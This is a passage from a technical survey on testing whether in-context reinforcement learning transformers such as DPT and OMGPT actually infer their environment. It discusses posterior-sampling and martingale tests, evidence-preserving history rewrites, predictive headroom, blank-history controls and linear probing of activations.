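The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of inference than they look. In MuJoCo, most demonstrators earn nearly the same under the altered physics as before, and a few earn much less. The demonstrator's reward falls from 1,000 to 222 on one balancing task and from about 3,390 to 2,264 on a hopping robot. Polubarov and colleagues built the demonstrators from existing recordings, and the large drops suggest that they did not retrain them for the new conditions. If so, a model that ignored the changes and behaved as it did in training would also score about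 1. The model may not need the history to recognise a robot either, because tasks with different input formats have separate input and output layers.

Like the market test with α at 12, the setpoint test uses values beyond the training range. Success would point to extrapolation if the best behaviour at a setpoint of 100 differed noticeably from the best behaviour at 75. The scores do not show whether it does. One could check by giving the model a fixed history from the setpoint-75 task while it acts at setpoint 100. If its score stayed near 1, recalling the nearest training task would be enough to pass.

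The low scores do not show that the model is recalling its training data either. Training on 45 other robot-arm tasks may not produce a prior that includes closing a box, and then even perfect inference would have no suitable task to select. Polubarov and colleagues cite an earlier argument that adapting to the new Meta-World tasks is unrealistic without additional information. They also acknowledge that the model explores poorly without demonstrations, so it may never have collected the evidence needed to infer the task. The model's fixed input and output formats prevent a harder test on an entirely new domain.

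## Rewriting the history without changing its evidence

The tests so far change what the model can learn from its input, or the conditions it works under, and check whether its decisions change as they should. Researchers can also rewrite a history without changing the evidence it contains about the environment, so that exact Bayesian inference must give the same answer. In a related test, the model extends the history with its own predictions. These add no evidence, so its action probabilities should stay the same on average. Both tests are relevant to the well-known claim that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer performs posterior sampling.

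### The posterior-sampling claim

A posterior sampler draws one environment from the posterior and takes the action that is optimal in it. Lee and colleagues proved that DPT's actions follow the same distribution, under two main assumptions. The first is that the trained network outputs exactly the right probabilities for every possible input:

$$M_\theta(a\mid X,H)=P_{\text{pre}}(a\mid X,H)$$

where $P_{\text{pre}}$ is the distribution of the training data. The second, which they call compliance, is the familiar condition that the behaviour policy chooses actions from the history alone.

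For bandits, the theorem follows from the earlier result that the ideal output under cross-entropy is the posterior distribution of the optimal action. When actions also change the state, the theorem requires a modified DPT that sees its own earlier actions in the current episode. The original DPT only approximates this modified version.

The first assumption is the demanding one. Lee and colleagues support it with a bound on the expected squared distance between the network's probabilities and the right ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is at most

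$$\frac{8\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}$$

where N is the number of training samples and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of functions the network can represent. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but their basic bandit model had 80,000 training samples. Its four layers hold about 49,000 weights if they follow the usual proportions of GPT-2. At 32 bits per weight, the bound comes to about 109, while the squared distance can never exceed 4. The bound also covers only the average over training inputs, whereas the theorem assumes a perfect fit on every input. The proof therefore leaves open how close a real DPT comes to posterior sampling.

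### Histories with equal evidence

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything the history reveals about the environment. In a bandit whose rewards have normal noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, it consists of each arm's pull count $N_a$ and total reward $S_a$. If $\mu_a$ is the arm's true average, the probability of the rewards is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_a \mu_a S_a-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a \mu_a^2N_a\Big)$$

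and the factor left out does not depend on any $\mu_a$.

For example, suppose one history has rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm, and another has 0.5 twice. With a variance of 0.09, the first pair is less likely than the second by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This factor is the same whatever the arm's true average, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares environments. Both histories therefore lead to the same posterior, so a posterior sampler must choose each arm with the same probability after either. The order of the pulls is irrelevant for the same reason.

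When rewards are only 0 or 1, the counts $N_a$ and totals $S_a$ are again sufficient. In a linear bandit, where each arm has a known feature vector $x_a$ and all arms share hidden parameters, the sums $\sum_a N_a x_ax_a^\top$ and $\sum_a x_aS_a$ are sufficient.

Reordering the history preserves its evidence only if the order carries no information about the environment, and OMGPT's initial training pool violates this condition. Late prices in that pool are better clues to the environment than early ones, so an exact Bayesian should change its answer when the order changes. A reordering test on OMGPT would have to account for this.

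### Beliefs after generated outcomes

The second condition is the martingale property, which means that generating another step from the model's own predictions doesn't change its choice probabilities on average. Suppose arm B pays 1 with probability 0.6, while arm A pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.3, and both values are equally likely. A posterior sampler picks A with probability 0.5. If the next generated step draws B, the result gives no information about A, so the probability stays at 0.5. If it draws A, the predicted chance of a payoff is 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. A payoff raises the probability that A is the better arm to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and a failure lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. The average over these two outcomes is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before the draw.

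The same holds for any number of generated steps m:

$$\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid H_{n+m})\mid H_n\big]=\pi(a\mid H_n)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid H)$ is the probability of choosing arm a, $H_n$ is a history of n pulls, and the average is over continuations that the model itself generates. Individual continuations may change the probability a lot, but the changes must average to zero.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced this as a test for language models. The paper gives the example of a drug trial that has data on 50 of its 100 patients. The company asks a language model to generate data for the other 50 and uses the result to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the generated data shifts the model's predictions on average, the model appears to have gained knowledge even though no new patients were observed.

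Falck and colleagues tested models available at the time, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. Given 50 observed results of a biased coin, most models behaved like a Bayesian reference model when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 results, more of the models drifted. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly from Bayesian behavior in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 did so in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on short texts about symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

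As a precaution, they ran the Bayesian reference model through the same sampling procedure and counted a result as a violation only if it fell outside the reference model's range. They also kept most continuations short, because small errors accumulate. A network with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one error over 25 steps and a 99 per cent chance over 450.

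Models more similar to DPT do better on this test. *Position* (2025) reports a first check on prior-fitted networks, transformers trained on simulated datasets to make Bayesian predictions. Their uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few generated steps, which violates the property being tested, and then stayed stable.

### Both tests on DPT

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* applies both conditions to DPT. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers, with vectors of 32 numbers, on three kinds of bandit. The Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits have five arms, whose average rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Gaussian rewards have normal noise with a variance of 0.09, and Bernoulli rewards are 0 or 1. The linear bandits have ten arms and two hidden parameters.

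To test the first condition, the researchers rewrote histories in two ways. Sorting puts the pulls in ascending order of reward. Reward replacement keeps the sequence of arms but gives each arm new rewards, equal to its old average plus random noise that adds up to zero. Both leave each arm's number of pulls and total reward unchanged. Replacement would turn Bernoulli rewards into values other than 0 and 1, so they only sorted those histories. For each test, they drew 5,000 new environments, with one history each, and compared the arm probabilities before and after rewriting.

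DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate the rewards that the martingale test needs. The researchers therefore built two variants with a second output for rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the optimal action and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling. For each kind of bandit, in both offline and online modes, they fixed a starting history and had the variant continue it 5,000 times, for 50 to 450 steps.

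The networks failed almost every test. All 168 tests of the first condition rejected it at the 5 per cent level, across the three models, the three bandits and histories of 25 to 500 pulls. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the condition held. The largest here was 0.0002, and many were below 10^−300. DPT′ failed all 80 of its martingale tests, and GDPT failed 78 of its 80. Both exceptions were on Bernoulli bandits with histories that GDPT had collected itself. One history had 50 pulls and was continued for 100 steps (p = 0.099), and the other had 100 pulls and was continued for 400 steps (p = 0.094).

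The decisions were often still good. On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, and in the offline mode DPT′ chose arms about as good as Thompson sampling's. The researchers conclude that a model can match Thompson sampling's performance without being a posterior sampler. This agrees with the earlier point that regret is a poor guide to inference.

They also note that the networks' action probabilities differed from Thompson sampling's even where performance was similar. This difference is less informative for Gaussian bandits, because even a network that fitted its training data perfectly would show it. The standard Gaussian version of Thompson sampling assumes a normal prior, but the arms' averages come from a uniform one, so Lee and colleagues call it "partially misspecified".

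### How large the violations are

A p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the effect. Suppose sorting raises an arm's probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across histories. Over 5,000 histories, the average is then seven standard errors from zero. This gives a p-value of about 10^−12, even though a change of 0.001 would not make any decision noticeably worse.

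The published p-values can be converted into a relative effect size. The researchers used Hotelling's test, a version of the paired t-test that handles all arms together. Its statistic is

$$T^2=N\,\bar Z^\top S^{-1}\bar Z$$

where N is the number of histories, $\bar Z$ the average change in the arm probabilities and S the covariance of the changes. Take DPT on Gaussian bandits with offline histories of 50 pulls. Sorting gave a p-value of about 10^−112, which corresponds to a $T^2$ of about 525. The average change is thus about a third of a standard deviation, measured in the direction where it is most consistent. With the same average and spread, 50 histories would have given a p-value of 0.26. But if the standard deviation is one percentage point, the average change is a third of a point, and if it is 30 points, the change is ten. The paper does not give this spread in its text.

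The average can also hide large changes. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the five arms have the same prior, and sorting and replacement treat them alike. If a network also treats them alike, so that renaming the arms only renames its outputs, its average change must be the same for every arm. Since the five changes always add up to zero, each average is zero. Such a network would pass the test even if sorting changed its choice on every history.

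The rejections on these two bandits therefore mean that rewriting the history favours particular arm labels on average, for example by making arm 3 more likely and arm 5 less likely. This violates posterior sampling, because a posterior sampler's probabilities would not change. But we can learn little from it about how much the order of a typical history matters. The argument does not apply to the linear bandits, where each arm has its own fixed features.

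Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose to measure what order sensitivity costs. Write b for the Bayesian probabilities, $q^g$ for the network's probabilities when the history is in order g, and $\bar q$ for their average over orders. With KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they show that

$$\mathbb E_g\,\text{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\text{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

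The left side is the expected extra log loss compared with exact Bayes. On the right, J is the part due to order, and it is zero only if order makes no difference.

For example, suppose the Bayesian probability of an arm is 0.70, and a network assigns it 0.75 with the history in one order and 0.65 in another. The two predictions average 0.70, so all the extra loss comes from order. That loss is only 0.006 nats per prediction, although reordering the history changes the probability by ten percentage points.

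Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of coin flips, with several ways of encoding each flip's position. All the networks that received positions were sensitive to order. After 200 flips, their extra loss was about 0.002 bits per flip averaged over orders, and less than 0.01 bits in the worst order sampled. With enough data, a significance test would reject the hypothesis that these networks are exactly Bayesian, even though they predict almost as well as an exact Bayesian would.

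The martingale property also has a graded measure. *Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) uses a regression to measure how well a language model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change of belief. Under exact Bayesian updating, the current belief should not predict this direction at all. They found that it did in forecasting, value questions and the review of academic papers. A similar score computed over many starting histories of a bandit would show how strong the drift is. The published martingale tests on DPT′ and GDPT measure the drift very precisely, but from a single starting history in each setting.

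### Sorted and replaced histories are unusual inputs

Neither kind of rewritten history resembles the training data. A sorted history begins with the worst rewards and ends with the best, as if every arm had improved over time. The probability that 50 random pulls would produce this order is about 1 in 10^64.

The researchers drew the replacement noise uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives a variance of about 0.33, compared with 0.09 in training. A history of 100 pulls rewritten in this way is typically more than 10^50 times less likely than the original. A Bayesian who knows the variance ignores this drop, because the factor is the same for every environment. If the variance is uncertain, though, the widely scattered rewards suggest noisier arms, so a Bayesian should be less sure which arm is best. The training data fix the variance, so the ideal network would know it, but failing the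 replacement test does not rule out a network that performs Bayesian inference with an uncertain noise level.

Lee and colleagues' theorem still implies that DPT should pass, because the theorem assumes a perfect fit on all inputs. Training can bring a network close to a perfect fit only on histories like those it has seen. The rejections refute the idealised claim, but DPT may still approximate posterior sampling on ordinary histories.

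Testing the weaker claim requires a measure that captures the size of each change and ignores its direction. One could take the same history in two random orders, record how far apart the network's two sets of probabilities are, and average that distance over many histories. Averaging the signed changes would not work with random shuffling. If the behaviour policy picks arms without regard to past results, the original and shuffled histories have the same distribution, so the average change is zero for any network. The researchers chose sorting and replacement to avoid this problem.

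The network's design also affects whether it depends on the order of the history. Lee and colleagues gave their DPT no information about position and, except for the linear bandits, shuffled the histories during training. The later study used learned positions, which make it easier for a network to pick up this dependence.

### Generated rewards that are too high

The martingale test has a more basic problem for DPT′. It applies only if the generated rewards follow the model's own beliefs about the arm it draws. DPT′ learns from pairs of an optimal action and that action's reward, so it generates the rewards an arm would earn if it were the best one. The paper does not explain how it ties the reward to the drawn action, but an exact Bayesian would fail the test on either plausible reading.

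Take the two arms from before and suppose that DPT′ has learned its training distribution perfectly. In half of all environments, the optimal action is A and pays with probability 0.9. In the other half it is B and pays with probability 0.6. DPT′ therefore draws A half the time, and whenever it does, it generates a payoff with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. The probability of choosing A after such a draw averages

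$$0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.125=0.6875$$

After a draw of B, it stays at 0.5. The average is then about 0.594, although the martingale property requires 0.5. The average rises to 0.672 after a second generated step and approaches 1 over a long continuation. It rises because each time the model draws A, it generates the rewards of a good A and then updates on them as evidence that A is good.

On the other reading, the reward output does not depend on which arm was drawn. It would then generate a payoff with probability 0.75, the average for optimal actions, and the probability of choosing A would rise to 0.547 after one step. This drift is smaller than on the first reading, but the exact Bayesian still fails the test.

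In the five-armed bandits, the best arm has an average of 0.83 before any evidence, compared with 0.5 for an arm chosen at random. The gap narrows as the history identifies the best arm. Even a perfect posterior sampler trained this way would also fail the test, so the 80 failures of DPT′ are not evidence that it departs from Bayesian inference.

GDPT avoids this problem in principle. Its training records contain the rewards of whichever arm Thompson sampling pulled, good or bad. In the example, it would learn that A gives a reward with probability 0.6, and the average would stay at 0.5. This works only if the reward output depends on the drawn arm. Otherwise, strong and weak arms would generate rewards from the same distribution.

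Even then, a model that copies its training data perfectly can fail the test if the Thompson sampler used the wrong prior. Suppose that in the example the sampler's prior probability that A is the good kind was 0.8, while the true figure is 0.5. GDPT would copy the sampler's actions and choose A with probability 0.8, but would generate rewards at the true rate. After one step, the average probability of choosing A would fall to 0.72. The Gaussian bandits have a much milder mismatch of this type, between Thompson sampling's normal prior and the arms' uniform prior. With 5,000 continuations, a test can detect even a slight drift.

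On Bernoulli bandits, Thompson sampling can use the correct uniform prior. GDPT came closest to passing on these bandits, which account for both exceptions and several other p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. But every Bernoulli test that started from a history of 200 pulls or more rejected the martingale property, with p-values below 10^−23. These results are the paper's best evidence of a real departure from that property, but the paper describes the reward outputs of both variants as Gaussian. If that includes the Bernoulli bandits, the continuations contain rewards such as 0.4, which no Bernoulli arm can produce.

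A sounder test would use a reward output trained on every arm, with the arm as an input. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) uses this kind of prediction to build a posterior sampler. Its sequence model fills in the unobserved outcomes for every action, and the sampler takes the action with the highest average. The sampler's difference from exact posterior sampling is bounded by how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the true distribution would, and the bound holds for histories from any adaptive policy. Combining such a reward model with DPT's action probabilities would give continuations on which an exact Bayesian passes the test.

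### A network that ignores order

To test whether sensitivity to order explains the failures, the researchers rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for Gaussian bandits so that sorting or otherwise reordering the history could not change the output. They removed the position information, let every pull attend to every other pull, and averaged the resulting vectors before the output. Both models still failed all the replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed all the martingale tests. The researchers infer that sensitivity to order is not the main cause of the violations.

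The rebuilt networks still fail two kinds of test, both of which have problems described above. The replaced rewards are far noisier than any in training, and DPT′ generates continuations on which even an exact Bayesian would fail. The experiment shows that removing order sensitivity is not enough to pass these tests, but it does not show that the rebuilt networks depart from posterior sampling on ordinary histories.

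Order invariance also doesn't guarantee that a model will pass the martingale test. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, give a small counterexample in which a model predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. The model gives each of the first two values a 2/3 probability of being 1. Its probability that the third value is 0 is the average of the first two values. Swapping those two values doesn't change the prediction, so the model ignores their order. But if the first value is 1, the model gives the second a 1/3 probability of being 0, while its expected probability that the third is 0 is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 5/6. Its predictions change on average from one position to the next, although it has received no new data.

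### Recall passes both tests

Neither test can show whether a network recalls its training environments, because such recall is exact Bayesian inference, as explained earlier. The weight that a network doing this gives each stored environment depends on the history only through the counts and totals, so rewriting the history without changing them doesn't change the weights. If the network also generates rewards from those weights, its action probabilities form a martingale.

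Conversely, a network can infer the environment from the whole prior and still fail. It might give recent pulls more weight, or give every observation only half the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the second case, the probability of choosing A in the two-arm example would fall from 0.5 to 0.495 after one generated step. The table assumes that the model's reward output follows its own beliefs.

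| Model | Same evidence, same answer | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| Inference over the full prior | Passes | Passes |
| Recall of training environments | Passes | Passes |
| Fixed mixture of the two | Passes | Usually fails |
| Inference that gives every observation too little weight | Passes | Usually fails |
| Inference that gives recent observations more weight | Fails | Usually fails |
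| Case lookup | Depends on how it measures similarity | Usually fails |

Case lookup fails the first test if it compares histories item by item, because sorting a history may change which stored case is closest to it. It passes if it compares only counts and totals.

A failure therefore rules out the two exact hypotheses in the top rows, but all the hypotheses below them remain possible, including several forms of inference and one of memorisation. To tell the two exact hypotheses apart, we still need to compare the network directly with the recall and full-prior formulas, preferably on ordinary histories, where its errors are likely to be smallest.

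## Checking that the test problem requires inference

Comparing a network with the recall and full-prior formulas is informative only if solving the test problem requires the history. If the current state reveals the environment, a model without memory can act as though it had inferred the environment. If the environments barely differ in the situations the model encounters, a model that ignores its history does no worse than one that uses it. Researchers can check for both conditions before they test any model.

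### How much the environment adds to a prediction

Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, propose a measure called predictive headroom. It is the information about the next state that knowing the environment adds for someone who already knows the current state and action. The state s plays the part of the query here. Let $T_\gamma(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of the next state $s'$ in environment $\gamma$. Let $\bar T$ be the average of these probabilities over environments, weighted by how often each is the true one when s and a occur. Headroom is then

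$$\mathbb E\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_\gamma(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]=I(\gamma;s'\mid s,a)$$

The best prediction a forecaster can make from s and a alone is $\bar T$, while one who also knows the environment predicts $T_\gamma$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left is the extra log loss from not knowing the environment, averaged over the collected data. It equals the conditional mutual information on the right, which is the information the environment and the next state share once s and a are known.

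For example, suppose a wind blows east or west with equal probability and always pushes an agent one cell. In a cell that the agent visits equally often under both winds, knowing the direction is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In a cell where 95 per cent of visits happen under the east wind, it is worth only 0.20 nats, because the agent's position already makes the east wind likely. If instead the wind always blows east and only its strength is unknown, headroom at the east wall is zero, because the wall stops the agent whatever the strength.

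To separate these causes, Smirnov and colleagues compute two reference values to compare with headroom. The fixed value compares environments over a set of states and actions chosen in advance and weights each environment by its prior probability. The matched value keeps those weights but uses the states and actions that actually occurred. Headroom, the visited value, uses the same states and actions as the matched value but weights each environment by how often it was the true one there. A drop from fixed to matched means that the agent spends its time where environments differ less. A drop from matched to visited usually means that the state reveals the environment.

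### Three problems with little headroom

Smirnov and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of random actions on each of three problems. The values are in nats.

| Problem | Hidden parameters | Fixed | Matched | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Direction and strength of a drift on a grid | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | Probability that an action fails, from 0 to 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
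| Attractor | Which of four corners pulls on a moving point | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In Wind, the environments differ a lot, but the agent's position reveals most of the difference. A steady drift carries the agent to one side of the grid, which accounts for most of the 88 per cent drop from the matched to the visited value. The earlier 29 per cent drop comes from where the agent spends its time, probably because walls block part of the drift.

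Resistance has little headroom anywhere. When an action would otherwise change the state, knowing the failure rate improves the prediction of whether it succeeds by only about 0.15 nats. On an empty grid, only three of the seven actions can change the state (the two turns and the step forward), and a step into a wall does nothing. Averaging over all seven actions lowers the improvement from 0.15 to the fixed value of 0.062 nats.

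In Attractor, the fixed and matched values are equal because the four corners' pulls differ by the same amount everywhere except near the edges. The visited value is low because the point's velocity, which is part of the state, accumulates the pull. The published settings imply that a point starting at rest near the centre has a velocity towards the hidden corner of about 0.22 along each axis after ten steps. That is roughly twice the random spread, so one velocity reading usually identifies the corner.

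If the state stores evidence in this way, resetting it should raise headroom, and it did. Moving the Wind agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and every two steps to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473, but resetting position alone raised it only to 0.143. Resets also change which states the agent visits, so Smirnov and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to lost evidence. The change in visited states matters less in Attractor, where the difference between environments is nearly the same everywhere.

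These measurements cover only one-step predictions under random actions. The researchers did not train policies or compare rewards. A trained policy visits different states, so its headroom has to be calculated from the data it collects. A visited value can also be low because some environments produce longer episodes and so contribute more data. The true environment is then easier to guess even if the state contains no evidence about it.

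In OMGPT's pricing problem, the query doesn't reveal the environment, because the simulator draws the two independently. In its queueing problem, the query includes the queue length, which reveals something about the hidden arrival rate because queues tend to be longer when that rate is high. Wang and colleagues compared OMGPT on queueing only with an algorithm that picks service rates at random, so its lower regret is weak evidence that it uses the history. A better comparison would be the best policy that sees only the queue length and the known cost.

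### What knowing the environment is worth

Headroom concerns predictions, but OMGPT and DPT choose actions. Knowing the environment can change the best action without improving predictions at all. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent crosses an empty grid to reach a goal that may lie to its left or its right. The goal's location does not affect where each move takes the agent, so knowing it does not help predict the next state, but it does determine whether the agent should go left or right.

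For decisions, the matching check is the gap in expected reward between the optimal policy and the best policy that ignores the history:

$$V=\mathbb E_X\Big[\mathbb E_\gamma\big[\max_a r_\gamma(X,a)\mid X\big]-\max_a\mathbb E_\gamma\big[r_\gamma(X,a)\mid X\big]\Big]$$

Here $r_\gamma(X,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in environment $\gamma$. The first term is the expected reward for someone who knows the environment. In the second, the same action must be used in every environment that the query leaves possible. Both terms condition on $X$, so the history-blind policy can use anything the query reveals. Decision theorists call $V$ the expected value of perfect information.

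Take the two equally likely markets from the earlier example of a seller stuck at a price of 1.5. Expected demand is 2 − a in one and 0.8 − 0.2a in the other. A seller who knows the market charges 1 or 2 and earns 1 or 0.8, an average of 0.9. A seller who ignores the history earns on average

$$\tfrac12\big[(2-a)a+(0.8-0.2a)a\big]=1.4a-0.6a^2$$

This peaks at 0.817, at a price of 7/6 (about 1.17). The gap is 0.083 per step, about 9 per cent of the revenue available.

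The table compares this pair with two others. The second pair also comes from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the headroom for predicting demand at the best history-blind price, if the demand noise has variance 1.

| Expected demand in the two markets | Best prices | Best history-blind price | Revenue, market known | Revenue, history ignored | Gap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
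| 2 − a and 0.8 − 0.2a | 1 and 2 | 1.17 | 0.900 | 0.817 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 1 − a and 1 − 2a | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 8 − 4a and 4 − 2a | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.34 |

The third pair has by far the most headroom but no gap. One market is twice the size of the other, so a few sales are enough to tell them apart, but the best price is 1 in both, so a model could set the best price without inferring which market it is in. In the first pair, a single sale gives very little information about which market it came from, yet knowing the market is worth 9 per cent of revenue.

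The same calculation gives a baseline for OMGPT's main pricing problem. Expected revenue is linear in the hidden parameters, so the best price that ignores the history depends only on their averages, which are 1 for each entry of $\alpha$ and 0.55 for each entry of $\beta$. That price is 1/(2 × 0.55), or 0.91, for every query. Charging it at every step gives a regret of about 0.3 per step, or roughly 30 over 100 steps. A model's regret is therefore evidence that it uses the history only if it is clearly below 30, since a constant price can achieve 30.

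### How much of the gap a history can close

Even when the gap is positive, a particular history may not help. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) uses the term "uninformative price" for a price where all the possible demand curves cross, such as 1.5 in the first pair. After twenty sales at 1.5, the best possible seller still loses 0.083 per step compared with one who knows the market. After twenty sales at 0.5, where expected demand is 1.5 in one market and 0.7 in the other, the loss falls to about 0.012.

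*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) studies this remaining loss, the difference between the best decision from the data and the best decision with the parameters known. In many cases, a mutual information bounds this loss from above. In those cases, knowing the environment cannot improve the decision much if there is little headroom for the quantity that determines the loss. In pricing, that quantity has to be the optimal price. The first pair shows that headroom for demand at one price is not a substitute.

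The amount of history a problem requires also matters. *RMBench* (2026), a set of robot tasks, classifies each task by the minimum number of past observations that an optimal policy must retain. Without noise, one sale at any price except 1.5 would identify the market in the first pair, so a model could handle that case by checking a single number. Identifying OMGPT's twelve hidden parameters would take at least twelve sales, even without noise.

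When nobody can calculate the two ends of the gap, researchers have to estimate them by training models. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, call a problem "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state do better, other things being equal. They use a memoryless agent for the lower end and an agent with perfect memory or the full state for the upper end. But other things are often not equal, and on most of the simulated robots they examined, networks with memory did better seeing only part of the state than memoryless networks did seeing all of it. This result reflects the type of network as well as the missing information. Pricing and inventory simulators avoid this problem because researchers can compute both ends directly.

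### Removing the history

A blank-history control shows whether a particular model uses its history, whereas the gap describes only the problem. The researcher gives the model the same query twice, once with the real history and once with none, and compares the actions. Unlike a history swap, which replaces the evidence, a blank history removes it, so the output shows what the model does before it has learned anything about the environment. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* interprets a network's action probabilities on an empty history as its prior.

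An empty history is a normal input for these models, because every run starts with one. Filling the history with zeros or random numbers would be a different test, because training never included such histories. In the inventory problem with carried-over stock, stock always starts at zero, so an empty history combined with a stock of 7 is as unfamiliar as the altered contexts in the query swap.

The best history-blind policy loses less than the blank-history output. In the first pair of markets, a model trained with squared error should start at a price of 1.5, which loses an average of 0.15 per step, while a price of 1.17 loses 0.083. If a long history brought the loss close to zero, a researcher who compared it only with the blank output would attribute an improvement of 0.15 to the history, although a better constant price would achieve 0.067 of it. The researcher therefore needs the computed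 floor as well as the blank output.

Training a separate model without histories does not solve this problem in pricing, because squared error would lead that model to 1.5 as well. It does help when a model relies on its history only because it was trained with one. In *WorldToken* (2026), policies trained on ten steps of history did worse on simulated robot tasks when the researchers shortened the history at test time, but training policies on short histories from the start recovered much of the lost success. A drop in performance after blanking the history thus measures how much a model relies on it, which can be more than the task requires.

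The control can also lead to the opposite mistake, concluding that a model ignores its history when it doesn't. If the real history consists of sales at 1.5, an ideal model charges 1.5 with or without that history. The test histories therefore need widely spread prices here too.

A more selective version removes only the relevant part of the history. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a set of long tasks for AI agents in simulated surroundings, removing the relevant cue lowered the success rate by 11.1 percentage points for one model and 21.4 for another. Replacing the whole history with a short statement of the needed fact raised success by 34.4 and 32.5 points compared with the full history. These models used the history but missed much of the information in it. The equivalent test in pricing would blank only the demands and keep the past prices, which would show how much a model gets from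 the prices alone. The model would first need some training on histories with missing demands, or the blanks themselves could disrupt its output.

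## Evidence from inside the model

Blanking the history shows whether a model uses it, but not what the model extracts from it. To find that out, researchers study the activations, the vectors the network computes at each position after each layer. They can try to read a quantity such as a demand parameter from the activations, or change the activations and observe how the output changes.

### Probing OMGPT

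A linear probe is a simple regression. The researcher runs the trained network on many histories, records the activation vector h at one position and layer, and fits

$$\hat z=u^\top h+b$$

where z is the quantity of interest and u and b are fitted weights. The network itself does not change. If the regression predicts z well on new histories, that layer contains information about z in a form that a weighted sum can extract. For a category, such as a type of demand, the researcher fits a linear classifier instead.

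Wang and colleagues applied this method to a 12-layer OMGPT they had trained on pricing problems, in which the demand function was linear or square with equal probability. Before using a probe, they recorded the model's activations at the last query of 500 test histories of 100 steps, half of each type. They plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. The two demand types were not clearly separated in the input or after layer 1, but they were well separated by layer 2, even though t-SNE was not given the types.

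Wang and colleagues then fitted probes for the demand type, the demand parameters and the optimal action on 1,024 random environments and histories, and tested them on 256 more. The error for the demand type became small after layer 1. The errors for the parameters and the optimal action both fell quickly until about layer 7 and then levelled off. These two errors diverged after layer 9, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network discarding information not needed to set the price. This is plausible because the optimal price depends on the demand parameters only through a ratio.

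Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting the optimal action is closely related to inferring the environment, but add that they "cannot establish a causal relationship".

The probes show that the network gathers information from the history. At the last query, the input vector contains only the latest outcome and the query, so anything else a probe reads there must have come through attention. The similar shape of the two error curves is weaker evidence. Each layer can bring in more of the history, so a probe's error would probably fall across layers for any quantity that depends on the history, whether or not the network uses that quantity to set the price.

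The curves also don't show how accurate the probes are, because Wang and colleagues rescaled the errors to lie between 0 and 1. Accuracy matters because a probe can partly predict the parameters even if the network has computed only the current demand curve. In the main pricing problem, this curve depends on just two numbers, $A=\alpha^\top X$ and $B=\beta^\top X$. When $A$ is high, each entry of $\alpha$ is more likely to be high. If each entry of the query is spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, a linear probe that reads $A$, $B$ and the query explains about an eighth of the variance in each parameter. Only a probe that explains more than that would suggest that the network has information it could use for other queries.

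### Why recall also makes parameters readable

A network that recalls training environments has to represent which of them fits the history, and a probe can turn that into a parameter estimate. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* shows how, using small transformers that predict sequences. When the researchers trained on three tasks, the activations in the middle layers were close to

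$$h\approx\mu+\sum_k w_k\theta_k+\nu$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a fixed vector for training task k, $w_k$ is a weight close to that task's posterior probability, $\mu$ is the average activation, and $\nu$ depends on the latest item in the sequence. When there are fewer tasks than dimensions, a linear probe can usually convert each $\theta_k$ into task k's parameters $\gamma_k$. Its output is then $\sum_k w_k\gamma_k$, the posterior-weighted average of the stored parameters. The probe would be accurate in every training environment, even though the network only averages over the training environments it has stored.

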